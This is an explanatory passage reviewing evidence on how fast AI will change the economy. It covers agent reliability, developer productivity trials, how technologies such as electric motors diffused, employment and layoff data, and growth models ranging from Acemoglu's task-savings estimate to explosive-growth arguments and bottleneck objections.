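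The second result is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups. The October figure matches Naam's, but his includes an upward adjustment, so agents probably did somewhat worse on short tasks than the curve suggests. By both calculations, agents can attempt much longer tasks than they could in the spring but are only slightly more dependable on short ones. Agents might also look worse on short tasks than they are if researchers now do the easy ones in passing and record only the awkward ones as separate requests.

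### Experiments with programmers

Besides measuring how often agents succeed, researchers can run experiments to see whether programmers get more done with them. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

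The models in the trial, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now very old. The participants also knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, the new data suggest that more recent models do make developers faster. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, partly because some developers refuse to work without AI, and others took part but withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Both make the measured benefit too small.

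The other problem was that many developers now run several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure of output. Suppose a developer takes an hour to do a task alone, but can use four agents to do four tasks at once and finish them all in two hours. METR's measure would show that AI doubled the time per task, even though the developer's output per hour also doubled.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more usable software. According to a March 2026 note linked in METR's report, projects would not accept many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench. A test can confirm that a change fixes one fault without showing that the code is clear or fits with the rest of the program.

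Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with what programmers released. MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Low-quality code could explain this difference, but so could ordinary bottlenecks. If writing code were 36% of the work behind a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%, even if the AI's code were perfect. Programmers would still need as long as before to decide what to build, review the code and find users.

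### What unreliability means for each forecast

These results support the normal view's claim that high test scores don't quickly turn into work that nobody has to check. They are weaker evidence of how long the gap between scores and dependable work will last. Narayanan and Kapoor's June 2026 essay is titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The evidence on programmers fits the first half of that title well, but "won't" is a forecast, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

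The transformative view could be right even if AI remains very unreliable, because failures matter less in AI research than in most work. A company can have ten agents try an idea and keep the one result that works, provided it can tell which one that is. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. People who use AI in a hospital or a court can't discard failures so easily, because each mistake may affect a patient or a defendant. Unreliability is therefore a stronger argument against rapid change across the economy than against rapid progress inside AI companies, though companies still have no easy way to recognise a good research idea.

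A model could also become very capable without becoming dependable. Suppose a model could complete a 2,000-hour project, roughly a year's work, half the time. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would fail at about one in 2,900 one-hour tasks. If its success rate instead fell with task length as gently as Claude Opus 4.5's, it would fail at about one in 80. People make mistakes too, and in some jobs they fail more often than that. But at that rate, a business that gave the model a thousand one-hour tasks a day would get about a dozen failures daily. It might still need people to check the work long after the model had passed the milestone that many transformative forecasts rely on.

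Some of these figures will go out of date sooner than others. METR's 2025 trial tested tools that few programmers still use. OpenAI's success rates and Naam's estimates in minutes could be badly out of date by the spring of 2027. The findings of Rabanser and colleagues have lasted longer, since they cover two years of releases, but a single new model trained specifically for consistency might overturn them. The difference between coding activity and releases will probably change more slowly, because better models don't by themselves give a company more customers or quicker decisions.

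## How fast new technology spreads through an economy

Even a reliable AI agent has little effect on society until people use it and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come at this stage, because better models mostly speed up invention and do much less to speed up innovation and diffusion.

Radiology is an example of all three. The invention was the deep neural network, which by the mid-2010s was very good at recognising images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Innovation meant turning the method into software for particular scans and diseases. Diffusion is well advanced at the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, which according to Prospect uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. But the clinic employs 55%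 more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction, which he has since withdrawn.

One hospital's staffing depends on many things, including how many scans doctors order. Still, Narayanan notes in his slides that radiology's growth doesn't seem to come from any identified skill at which radiologists outperform AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

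The economic historian Paul David studied the best-known historical case, the adoption of electricity by American factories. Buteau summarises his figures in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share reached half about forty years after the electrical age began.

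Factory layout explains much of the delay. As Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email*, a factory of 1900 usually had one huge steam engine, which turned overhead shafts connected by belts to tightly packed machines. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. That often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to replace it. Productivity growth accelerated by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David found that the acceleration correlated with the installation of these smaller motors.

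AT&T was also slow to replace its switchboard operators with automatic switches. According to research by Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), quoted by the think tank AEI, nearly every other part of the business depended on the operators, so AT&T had to adapt both the company and the technology before automation could begin. Even then, automatic switching made financial sense only in larger markets.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a useful new technology can lower measured productivity at first and raise it later, a pattern that looks like a J on a graph. Firms that adopt the technology have to retrain staff and redesign processes, and official statistics mostly don't count that effort as investment. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a day, and the firm moves ten of them to reorganising the work around AI. It now makes 90 units, so measured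 productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. Later, the ten return to production, and with better methods the 100 employees make 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, which overstates the gain because the statistics also leave out the know-how the firm built up and is now using.

The three economists estimated that the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official figure if such investments in computers and software had been counted. Their model also implies that disappointing productivity figures are hard to interpret, because a firm wasting its money on AI and a firm halfway through a successful reorganisation can report the same dip. Researchers would have to look at what each firm has changed to tell them apart.

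Most offices don't need new wiring or buildings to use AI, since it runs on computers that people already have. This removes one cause of the forty-year delay but leaves the other, which was that owners had to work out a better way of organising production and then persuade themselves to abandon the old one.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly

Safety is their first reason. They describe about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals based on predictions of outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, because people find it hard to anticipate how a more complex model will behave. They also cite a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two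 thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan thinks AI now needs real-world learning. Cotra notes that caution slows this learning too, because people may not want to be the test subjects.

Laws often enforce this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think all of this regulation is good, and they find it credible that existing rules could produce a "runaway bureaucracy."

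A third obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through experience and rarely write down, such as why a company built its billing system in an odd way. An AI model can't read unrecorded knowledge, and the employees who have it are usually the ones the company would need to supervise the AI.

Finally, organisations have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor say earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI now speeds up further, so the remaining bottlenecks are usually elsewhere. Some are very hard to remove. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm done by the delay in replacing it.

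#### Software engineering

Software is a hard test for this argument, because it has few regulatory barriers and its workers have adopted AI faster than anyone else. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* divides the job into three stages: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and answering for it. AI has shortened the second stage. Among 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, AI agents raised the number of lines written eightfold, but releases rose by only the same 30% that Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported.

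How much this limits AI depends on the share of working time that the middle layer takes. The essay cites earlier studies in which programmers spent from 9% to 61% of their time on coding. If AI made coding instant and nothing else changed, output would rise by 10% at the low end of that range and by 156% at the high end. Narayanan suggested to Mounk that each layer takes about a third of the time, which would allow an increase of at most 50%. He added that the outer layers have grown to fill the time that AI saves.

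The essay predicts that those layers will survive better models. Once AI can make a given decision, every competitor can have it made just as cheaply, so people move on to harder decisions. Even if AI became dependable enough to release software alone, laws and professional norms could keep a person accountable for it, though society could choose otherwise. Mounk objected that new companies might design themselves around AI from the start, with far less human judgement than existing firms need. If such companies were cheaper and customers didn't mind, established firms would have to copy them or lose business. The GitHub data can't rule this out, because they mostly describe people fitting agents into existing ways of working.

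#### Legal services

In law, unlike in software, both the rules and the structure of competition resist change. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) examines why clients might not benefit even if AI does legal work well.

American states forbid practising law without a licence, and it is unclear how these rules apply to AI. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits over unlicensed practice in several states since 2011. The potential benefit of AI legal help is large. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit and responding isn't complicated.

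Lawyers also compete with each other. When both sides of a lawsuit can write motions twice as fast, each may write twice as many, and the client pays as much as before for the same chance of winning. Curl and his co-authors draw a parallel with the digitisation of documents, which made searching easier but gave each side far more to demand from the other. Average litigation costs at the largest American companies rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too thin to say how much of the increase was due to digitisation, and that the argument doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as writing a will.

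Even if AI makes legal drafting cheap and opposing lawyers don't use it to outdo each other with more documents, judges still have to read what lawyers file, and clients have to understand what they sign. A large increase in filings would mean longer waits for a judge unless courts changed their procedures.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project thinks this argument focuses too much on the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to buy it, connect it to its other systems and train its doctors to use it. Today a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether it has missed anything, without involving the hospital.

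The reply cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, 62% of programmers used AI to help with code, and 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. It predicts that all these figures will keep rising. It argues that AI spreads easily because it is general and in some ways resembles a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal, whereas factory owners had no such familiar way to use electric motors.

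They also argue that AI can transform society before most of the economy has adopted it. In their scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have few rules to follow and already use their own newest models. OpenAI's researchers, for example, now run several agents at once, which suggests that the argument that AI will spread slowly has little force for this group. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a related exception for misuse, because an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

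In the third part of its reply, the AI Futures Project expects that once AI companies have superintelligence, they will use it on the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It concedes that factories are harder because they need robots and new equipment, but expects AI to help there too.

A sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work needed for a firm to adopt it. It could connect itself to old software, interview employees about what they know, and plan a new division of labour. If it learned on the job as well as a good recruit, a firm could take it on as it takes on staff, which firms already know how to do. Tacit knowledge and reorganisation would then be much smaller obstacles than they are today.

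Other obstacles don't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI can't license itself to practise law or produce ten years of safety data in a month. When both sides of a lawsuit have it, neither gains an advantage. Governments could remove some of these limits, and competition between companies or countries might push them to. So the AI Futures Project has a strong answer on the barriers inside firms, if such AI arrives, but its answer on law and politics depends on a forecast of what governments will do.

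*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that safety-critical fields adopt technology slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The objection is fair if they take slow adoption to mean a small impact.

### Having access, using AI often and reorganising work

The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now, partly because they count different things. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but we still wouldn't know how many of them use it, for how long or for what. Survey results vary widely depending on what is counted.

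| Group | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, August 2024 | Any use of generative AI | 40% |
| US working hours, August 2024 | Time spent using generative AI | 0.5–3.5% |
| US doctors, 2024 | Asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | About 12% |
| Doctors, in a study the AI Futures Project cites | Using ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% |
| ChatGPT users, nearly a year after "thinking" models came out | Using one on a given day | Under 1% |
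| US firms, 2026 | Using AI in any business function | 22% |

The first two rows come from the same study, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In a 40-hour week, 0.5–3.5% is 12 to 84 minutes per worker, averaged over all workers. The study estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which in effect assumes that an hour with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it.

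The AI Futures Project replies that the time people spend using a technology is a poor measure of its importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could take a policy from a chatbot in a single session. It cites press reports that AI may have produced the formula behind Donald Trump's 2025 tariffs, which the government denies. But time spent does matter when judging the claim that AI will soon do much of the economy's work.

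The figures for doctors may differ because "clinical decisions" covers much more than a second opinion on a diagnosis. The lower figure, from an American Medical Association survey, had risen by only one percentage point in a year. Scott Alexander, a doctor and co-author of the reply, finds 76% believable based on what he sees among colleagues. Neither figure measures whether the way care is organised has changed.

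Use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically. Their low use before then had looked like strong evidence that people are slow to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a company doing the hard work of building a better product. But this one product change also removed a barrier almost at once, so not every learning curve takes years.

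#### ChatGPT and the Census figures

A widely shared chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison because social networks aren't much use until your friends join, and Netflix began with a limited catalogue and a subscription. They add that ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users a year later. Growth then picked up. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports 700 million weekly users by July 2025, who sent about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. More than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work. ChatGPT has clearly spread very quickly as a consumer product, but its effect on how people work is harder to see in these numbers.

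The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses is a better guide to adoption by firms, but the Bureau has changed the question. It used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks whether the firm uses AI in any business function. This includes companies that use AI only for marketing or accounts, so a chart that joins the two series shows a jump caused by the new wording. Under the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026.

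If adoption grows by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. If it follows an S-curve instead, as adoption often does, they would reach that share by late 2029. Either would be several times faster than the electrification of factories. But a firm can count as "using AI" in this survey if one department has a chatbot, which is more like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor than rebuilding the factory.

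### What has happened to jobs

Employment is a useful check because firms that have reorganised around AI should need different people. The aggregate figures show little sign of that so far. When Derek Thompson reviewed them in 2026, growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and even jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation had rising employment and wages.

The most discussed evidence that AI affects employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study of payroll records by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The title refers to young workers, who might be the first to suffer. In the first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 13% below that of their peers. In the August 2026 update, the gap was 19%, although they found no widespread displacement.

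AI is a plausible cause of the fall in jobs for beginners, since it is best at the well-defined tasks that firms give them. But the fall may also have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The economists compare workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks that hit all its jobs equally but can't fully remove the effect of a shock that leads firms to stop hiring juniors in particular.

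In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no effect on either in 11 exposed occupations, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out large average effects. These results and the Stanford gap can both be right, because the Danish data end in 2024, before capable agents, and an average over all ages could hide a loss among the youngest workers.

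AI as Normal Technology cites a paper by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for three and a half years, there would be about 10% fewer jobs than without AI. The paper doesn't count engineers who have become self-employed, so the true loss may be smaller.

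#### Layoffs and "AI washing"

Companies often blame AI for job cuts that have other causes, a practice critics call AI washing. In February 2026, the financial technology company Block cut 4,000 jobs and cited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In a survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a lack of money.

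Legal filings, by contrast, attribute few layoffs to AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. AI as Normal Technology reports that, according to the state's labour department, only Nespresso had ticked it by late May 2026, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may have reasons to leave the box blank, so this share, about 0.2%, is probably too low. The essay also argues that layoffs are the wrong place to look, because firms mostly respond to AI by hiring fewer people. The filings are good evidence against mass replacement of existing staff, but they reveal little about young people who weren't hired.

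Some executives cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

### What each view would have predicted

The evidence up to late 2026 roughly fits the normal view. Individuals use AI widely, firms use it more shallowly, and engineers write far more code without releasing much more software. The gap for young workers is larger than the 2025 essay might have led readers to expect, but economists would expect a normal technology to slow hiring in the most exposed jobs.

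The transformative view is also compatible with slow economic change at first. In *AI 2027*, most of the economy still looks familiar in late 2026, but AI has begun to take some jobs and the market for junior programmers is in turmoil. The dramatic changes come later, after AI has automated AI research, so ordinary unemployment figures in 2026 are very weak evidence against the scenario.

Writers who see AI as counterproductive would expect companies to buy it because of its reputation and workers to suffer for the mistake. The best evidence for this is that executives have cut staff in anticipation of AI. The 30% rise in software releases is evidence against the stronger claim that AI is useless, unless the extra software turns out to be worthless.

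Future data could distinguish the views more clearly. The normal view's account of software would be hard to defend if experienced engineers began to lose ground as beginners have, or if companies built around AI started to take customers from established firms. Rapid change in medicine or law would be stronger evidence against the normal view, which predicts the longest delays in those fields. The AI Futures Project's view would be harder to defend if AI companies had AI that could do nearly any office job, but other firms still employed people to do most of those jobs several years later.

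## From automated tasks to economic growth

The American economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Published estimates of what AI will add to that range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to more than 30. Economists who agree on what today's models do can still reach estimates at opposite ends of this range. Some add up the savings on the tasks AI makes cheaper. Others ask how fast an economy would grow if it could build workers as it builds machines, which depends on how much the work AI can't do limits the rest.

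### Adding up the savings

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on single tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. If a task makes up 5% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%. Acemoglu therefore needed only the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years and the average saving on them. He built these from four inputs:

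- *Exposure.* About 19.9% of work, weighted by its value, consists of tasks that AI could do or speed up. This uses ratings of language models' abilities from 2023.
- *Profitability.* Firms would find it worthwhile to use AI on about 23% of that work within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks.
- *Labour savings.* AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27%, the average of two experiments with early chatbots. One found a gain of 40% in writing and the other a gain of 14% in customer support.
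- *Labour's share of costs.* Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53% because he expected later uses of AI to involve tasks that are harder to learn than those in the experiments.

The table reruns the calculation with larger inputs.

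| Case | Share of tasks | Saving per task | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Firms use AI on all exposed tasks | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| The same, with twice the saving | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 0.56% |
| Half of all tasks, with twice the saving | 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% | 1.35% |

Even the last row is far below explosive growth. But the result differs 20-fold between the first row and the last, so economists using the same method can disagree widely. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and got 0.7 percentage points a year. In *The economic impact of AI*, the consultancy Oxford Economics expects AI to raise American productivity by around 3.5% over a decade in its central case, or about 0.3% a year. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two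 higher estimates from 2023: 1.5 points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

### Which of the inputs have aged

In a September 2026 working paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues put newer numbers into the same formula. They estimate that about 14% of the American economy's tasks, weighted by pay, were already seeing significant use of AI. They assume, based partly on Census surveys of firms, that workers or firms used it about one time in ten on those tasks, which makes 1.4% of all work. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and the 14% comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, so the source has an interest in the subject.

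If those figures are roughly right, AI has reached almost a third of Acemoglu's 4.6% with most of his ten years still to go. In the lowest of the paper's three scenarios, AI does 4% of all work by 2030 and productivity is 0.7% higher than it would have been without AI. AI would then reach Acemoglu's ten-year total about four years early.

The 23% is the most outdated input. It is based on computer vision, which often needs cameras and a system built for one workplace, whereas millions of people can use the same language model as soon as it comes out. The exposure ratings, from 2023, also predate models that can work as agents. The 27% saving has held up better, although it comes from experiments with older chatbots. Korinek and colleagues use savings equivalent to 26% in their lowest scenario and, for the present, 36% in their highest, based on field trials and on the firms furthest ahead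 with AI.

The formula also explains why AI's effect is hard to see in national statistics. With the 2026 inputs, it gives a total productivity gain so far of 0.25% to 0.4%, which is too small to separate from the ordinary ups and downs of a single year.

### From productivity to output

Output can rise much more than productivity because firms that automate a task also buy the equipment to do it. The paper's three scenarios, which run to 2030, show how large this effect can be. The paper doesn't assign them probabilities.

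| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth of output that year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
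| Wages in all other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For comparison, the American economy grew by 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it does, and it does 90% of those tasks on its own instead of helping a person with them. Nearly all the extra output then goes to the owners of capital, while workers as a group earn about what they would have without AI.

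That last result depends on how quickly investors supply new equipment. When Korinek and colleagues made the supply of capital respond much less, machines were scarce and earned their owners a lot. The extreme scenario's output gain fell from 32% to 21%, and the average wage ended up 9% lower than without AI. When they let investors supply any amount at an unchanged return, output rose by 43%. The average wage rose by 30% because plentiful machines made the remaining human work more valuable.

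The scenarios leave out robots and most of the feedback from AI research to better AI, both of which people who expect explosive growth consider essential. In this model, AI affects only office and professional work. The model lets a richer economy spend more on research, but by 2030 this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, even in the extreme scenario.

### When an economy can build its workers

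Tom Davidson made the modern case for explosive growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for such growth and nine objections to it.

Economists usually assume that an economy with twice as many workers and twice as many machines produces twice as much. If some of those workers also invent things, it produces more than twice as much, because everyone can use the same invention at once. Growth could therefore reinforce itself if extra output led to more workers. This once happened to some extent, since better harvests fed more people, who had more ideas. It stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, an economy has been able to use its profits to build more factories but not to produce more people.

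AI that can replace workers would restore the link. A company could spend its profits on chips and robots that do the work of extra staff, then spend the added profits on more of them. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* illustrates this with ten thousand robots that land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build enough equipment to double their number every year. By 2065 there are ten million. The doubling time then falls to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion. The essay expects nothing like this in the next few years but calls change on this scale possible within decades.

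A simple formula shows what full automation would need in order to reach 30% growth. Once machines do all the work, output grows each year by

improvement in machines + (share of output invested × output per dollar of machines) − wear and tear.

Today's economy, with its workers, produces about 40 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. It invests about 20% of that output and loses about 5% of its capital to wear each year. If machines could produce the same 40 cents without workers, investment would add 8% to capital each year, or 3% after wear. If the machines also improved by 4% a year, growth would start at 7% and take more than 30 years to reach 30%. If they improved by 10% a year, roughly as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would start at 13% and pass 30% after 12 years.

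Investment matters at least as much. If people invested half of what they produced, growth would start at 25% in the second case and pass 30% within three years. They might well invest that much, because the returns would be high. So full automation makes explosive growth possible but doesn't make it immediate. How soon it comes depends on how fast machines improve and how much people are willing to save. AI that speeds up research would make machines improve faster.

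Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that none of the nine objections rules out explosive growth. The objections include regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of controlling AI. They think explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly all work, but this estimate doesn't cover when that automation might happen.

Supporters also cite the rise in the rate of world economic growth over thousands of years. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as a reader of the Second Thoughts essay pointed out, world output has followed an ordinary exponential curve since 1950, with no sign that the growth rate is rising.

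### The bottleneck objection

The main economic objection is that people want different goods and services together, and having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one kind of work becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, buyers increase their relative use of it by only about 5%. Kinds of work with such a low elasticity are *complementary*, and any that fails to improve becomes a bottleneck.

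Take an economy in which half the spending goes on work that AI can do and half on work that only people can do, with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI makes the first half x times as productive and the second stays as it is, total output becomes

1 / (0.5/x + 0.5)

times what it was. As x grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second remains. The table gives the results for this economy and for two others in which AI does more of the work.

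| Productivity gain in the automated part | AI does 50% of work | AI does 90% | AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times the output | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Making half the economy infinitely productive thus only doubles output. Making that half ten times as productive achieves most of the gain, and another tenfold improvement adds little. But increasing the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output from ten times its original level to a hundred times.

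These limits are too low because the calculation holds output from the human tasks fixed, even though automation would free many workers to do them. If AI took over half of all tasks and every worker moved to the remaining half, those tasks would get twice the labour, and total output could rise fourfold instead of twofold. At 90% automation, the limit would be a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Not all workers can retrain as nurses or electricians, so the actual limit probably lies between the two figures.

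A limit on the level of output also doesn't prevent very fast growth before output reaches it. An economy that grew tenfold in ten years would grow by an average of 26% a year. At 2% a year, the same increase would take about 116 years.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Charles Jones of Stanford, who also worked on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, has done the most to quantify this objection. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, a step Jones calls a *weak link*.

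In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) first ask what would happen if AI became infinitely good at everything software now does. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5 output would rise by about 2%. They then ask the same about half of all labour, which is about a third of the economy and a rough stand-in for everything a person can do at a computer. The gain is 18% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, 50% at 0.5, 238% at 0.75, and infinite at 1.

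Much depends on this number, but its value is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that published estimates lie both below and above 1. The estimates also come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work, so they may be a poor guide to one in which machines can do nearly all of it.

The historical half of the paper gives automation a larger role than the 2% for software might suggest. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have helped little, because the other tasks would have held production back. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over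 in each year, a step they call "heroic". If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the measured advantage of machines across private business almost disappears.

Jones and Tonetti then project growth in two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. The equations give infinite income shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Incomes can't actually become infinite, so this result means only that growth explodes and the model stops being useful.

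The numbers are still preliminary. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones by the blogger Bayesian Investor, quotes 13% for the faster case in 2040.

### What happens when AI can do everything

Jones and his critics agree on more than the two projections suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can do every task, because no bottlenecks remain. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower scenario, growth figures alone couldn't distinguish these two economies for the next 75 years.

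The disagreement is therefore about the last few per cent of work and when AI will be able to do it. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A good enough robot could rewire a building, but it could not take over professional football if spectators want to watch people play. A shortage of footballers, however, would probably not hold back the production of food, medicine or houses. A task can limit the whole economy only if machines cannot do it and everything else depends on it, and the second condition is much harder to meet than the first.

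Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

Other models produce very fast growth long before automation is complete. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in Epoch AI's GATE model, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50–70% of tasks. These results are compatible with the weak-link calculation if automation happens fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move, automating 30% of tasks can at most double output. If output doubled within four years, growth would average about 20% a year, then slow down unless AI kept taking over new tasks. *Bridging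 Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

The pace of automation is also the input for which economists have the least evidence. Their models calculate a growth rate from an assumed schedule of automation, usually based on a view about how AI capability and adoption will develop.

### The growth path in *AI 2040*

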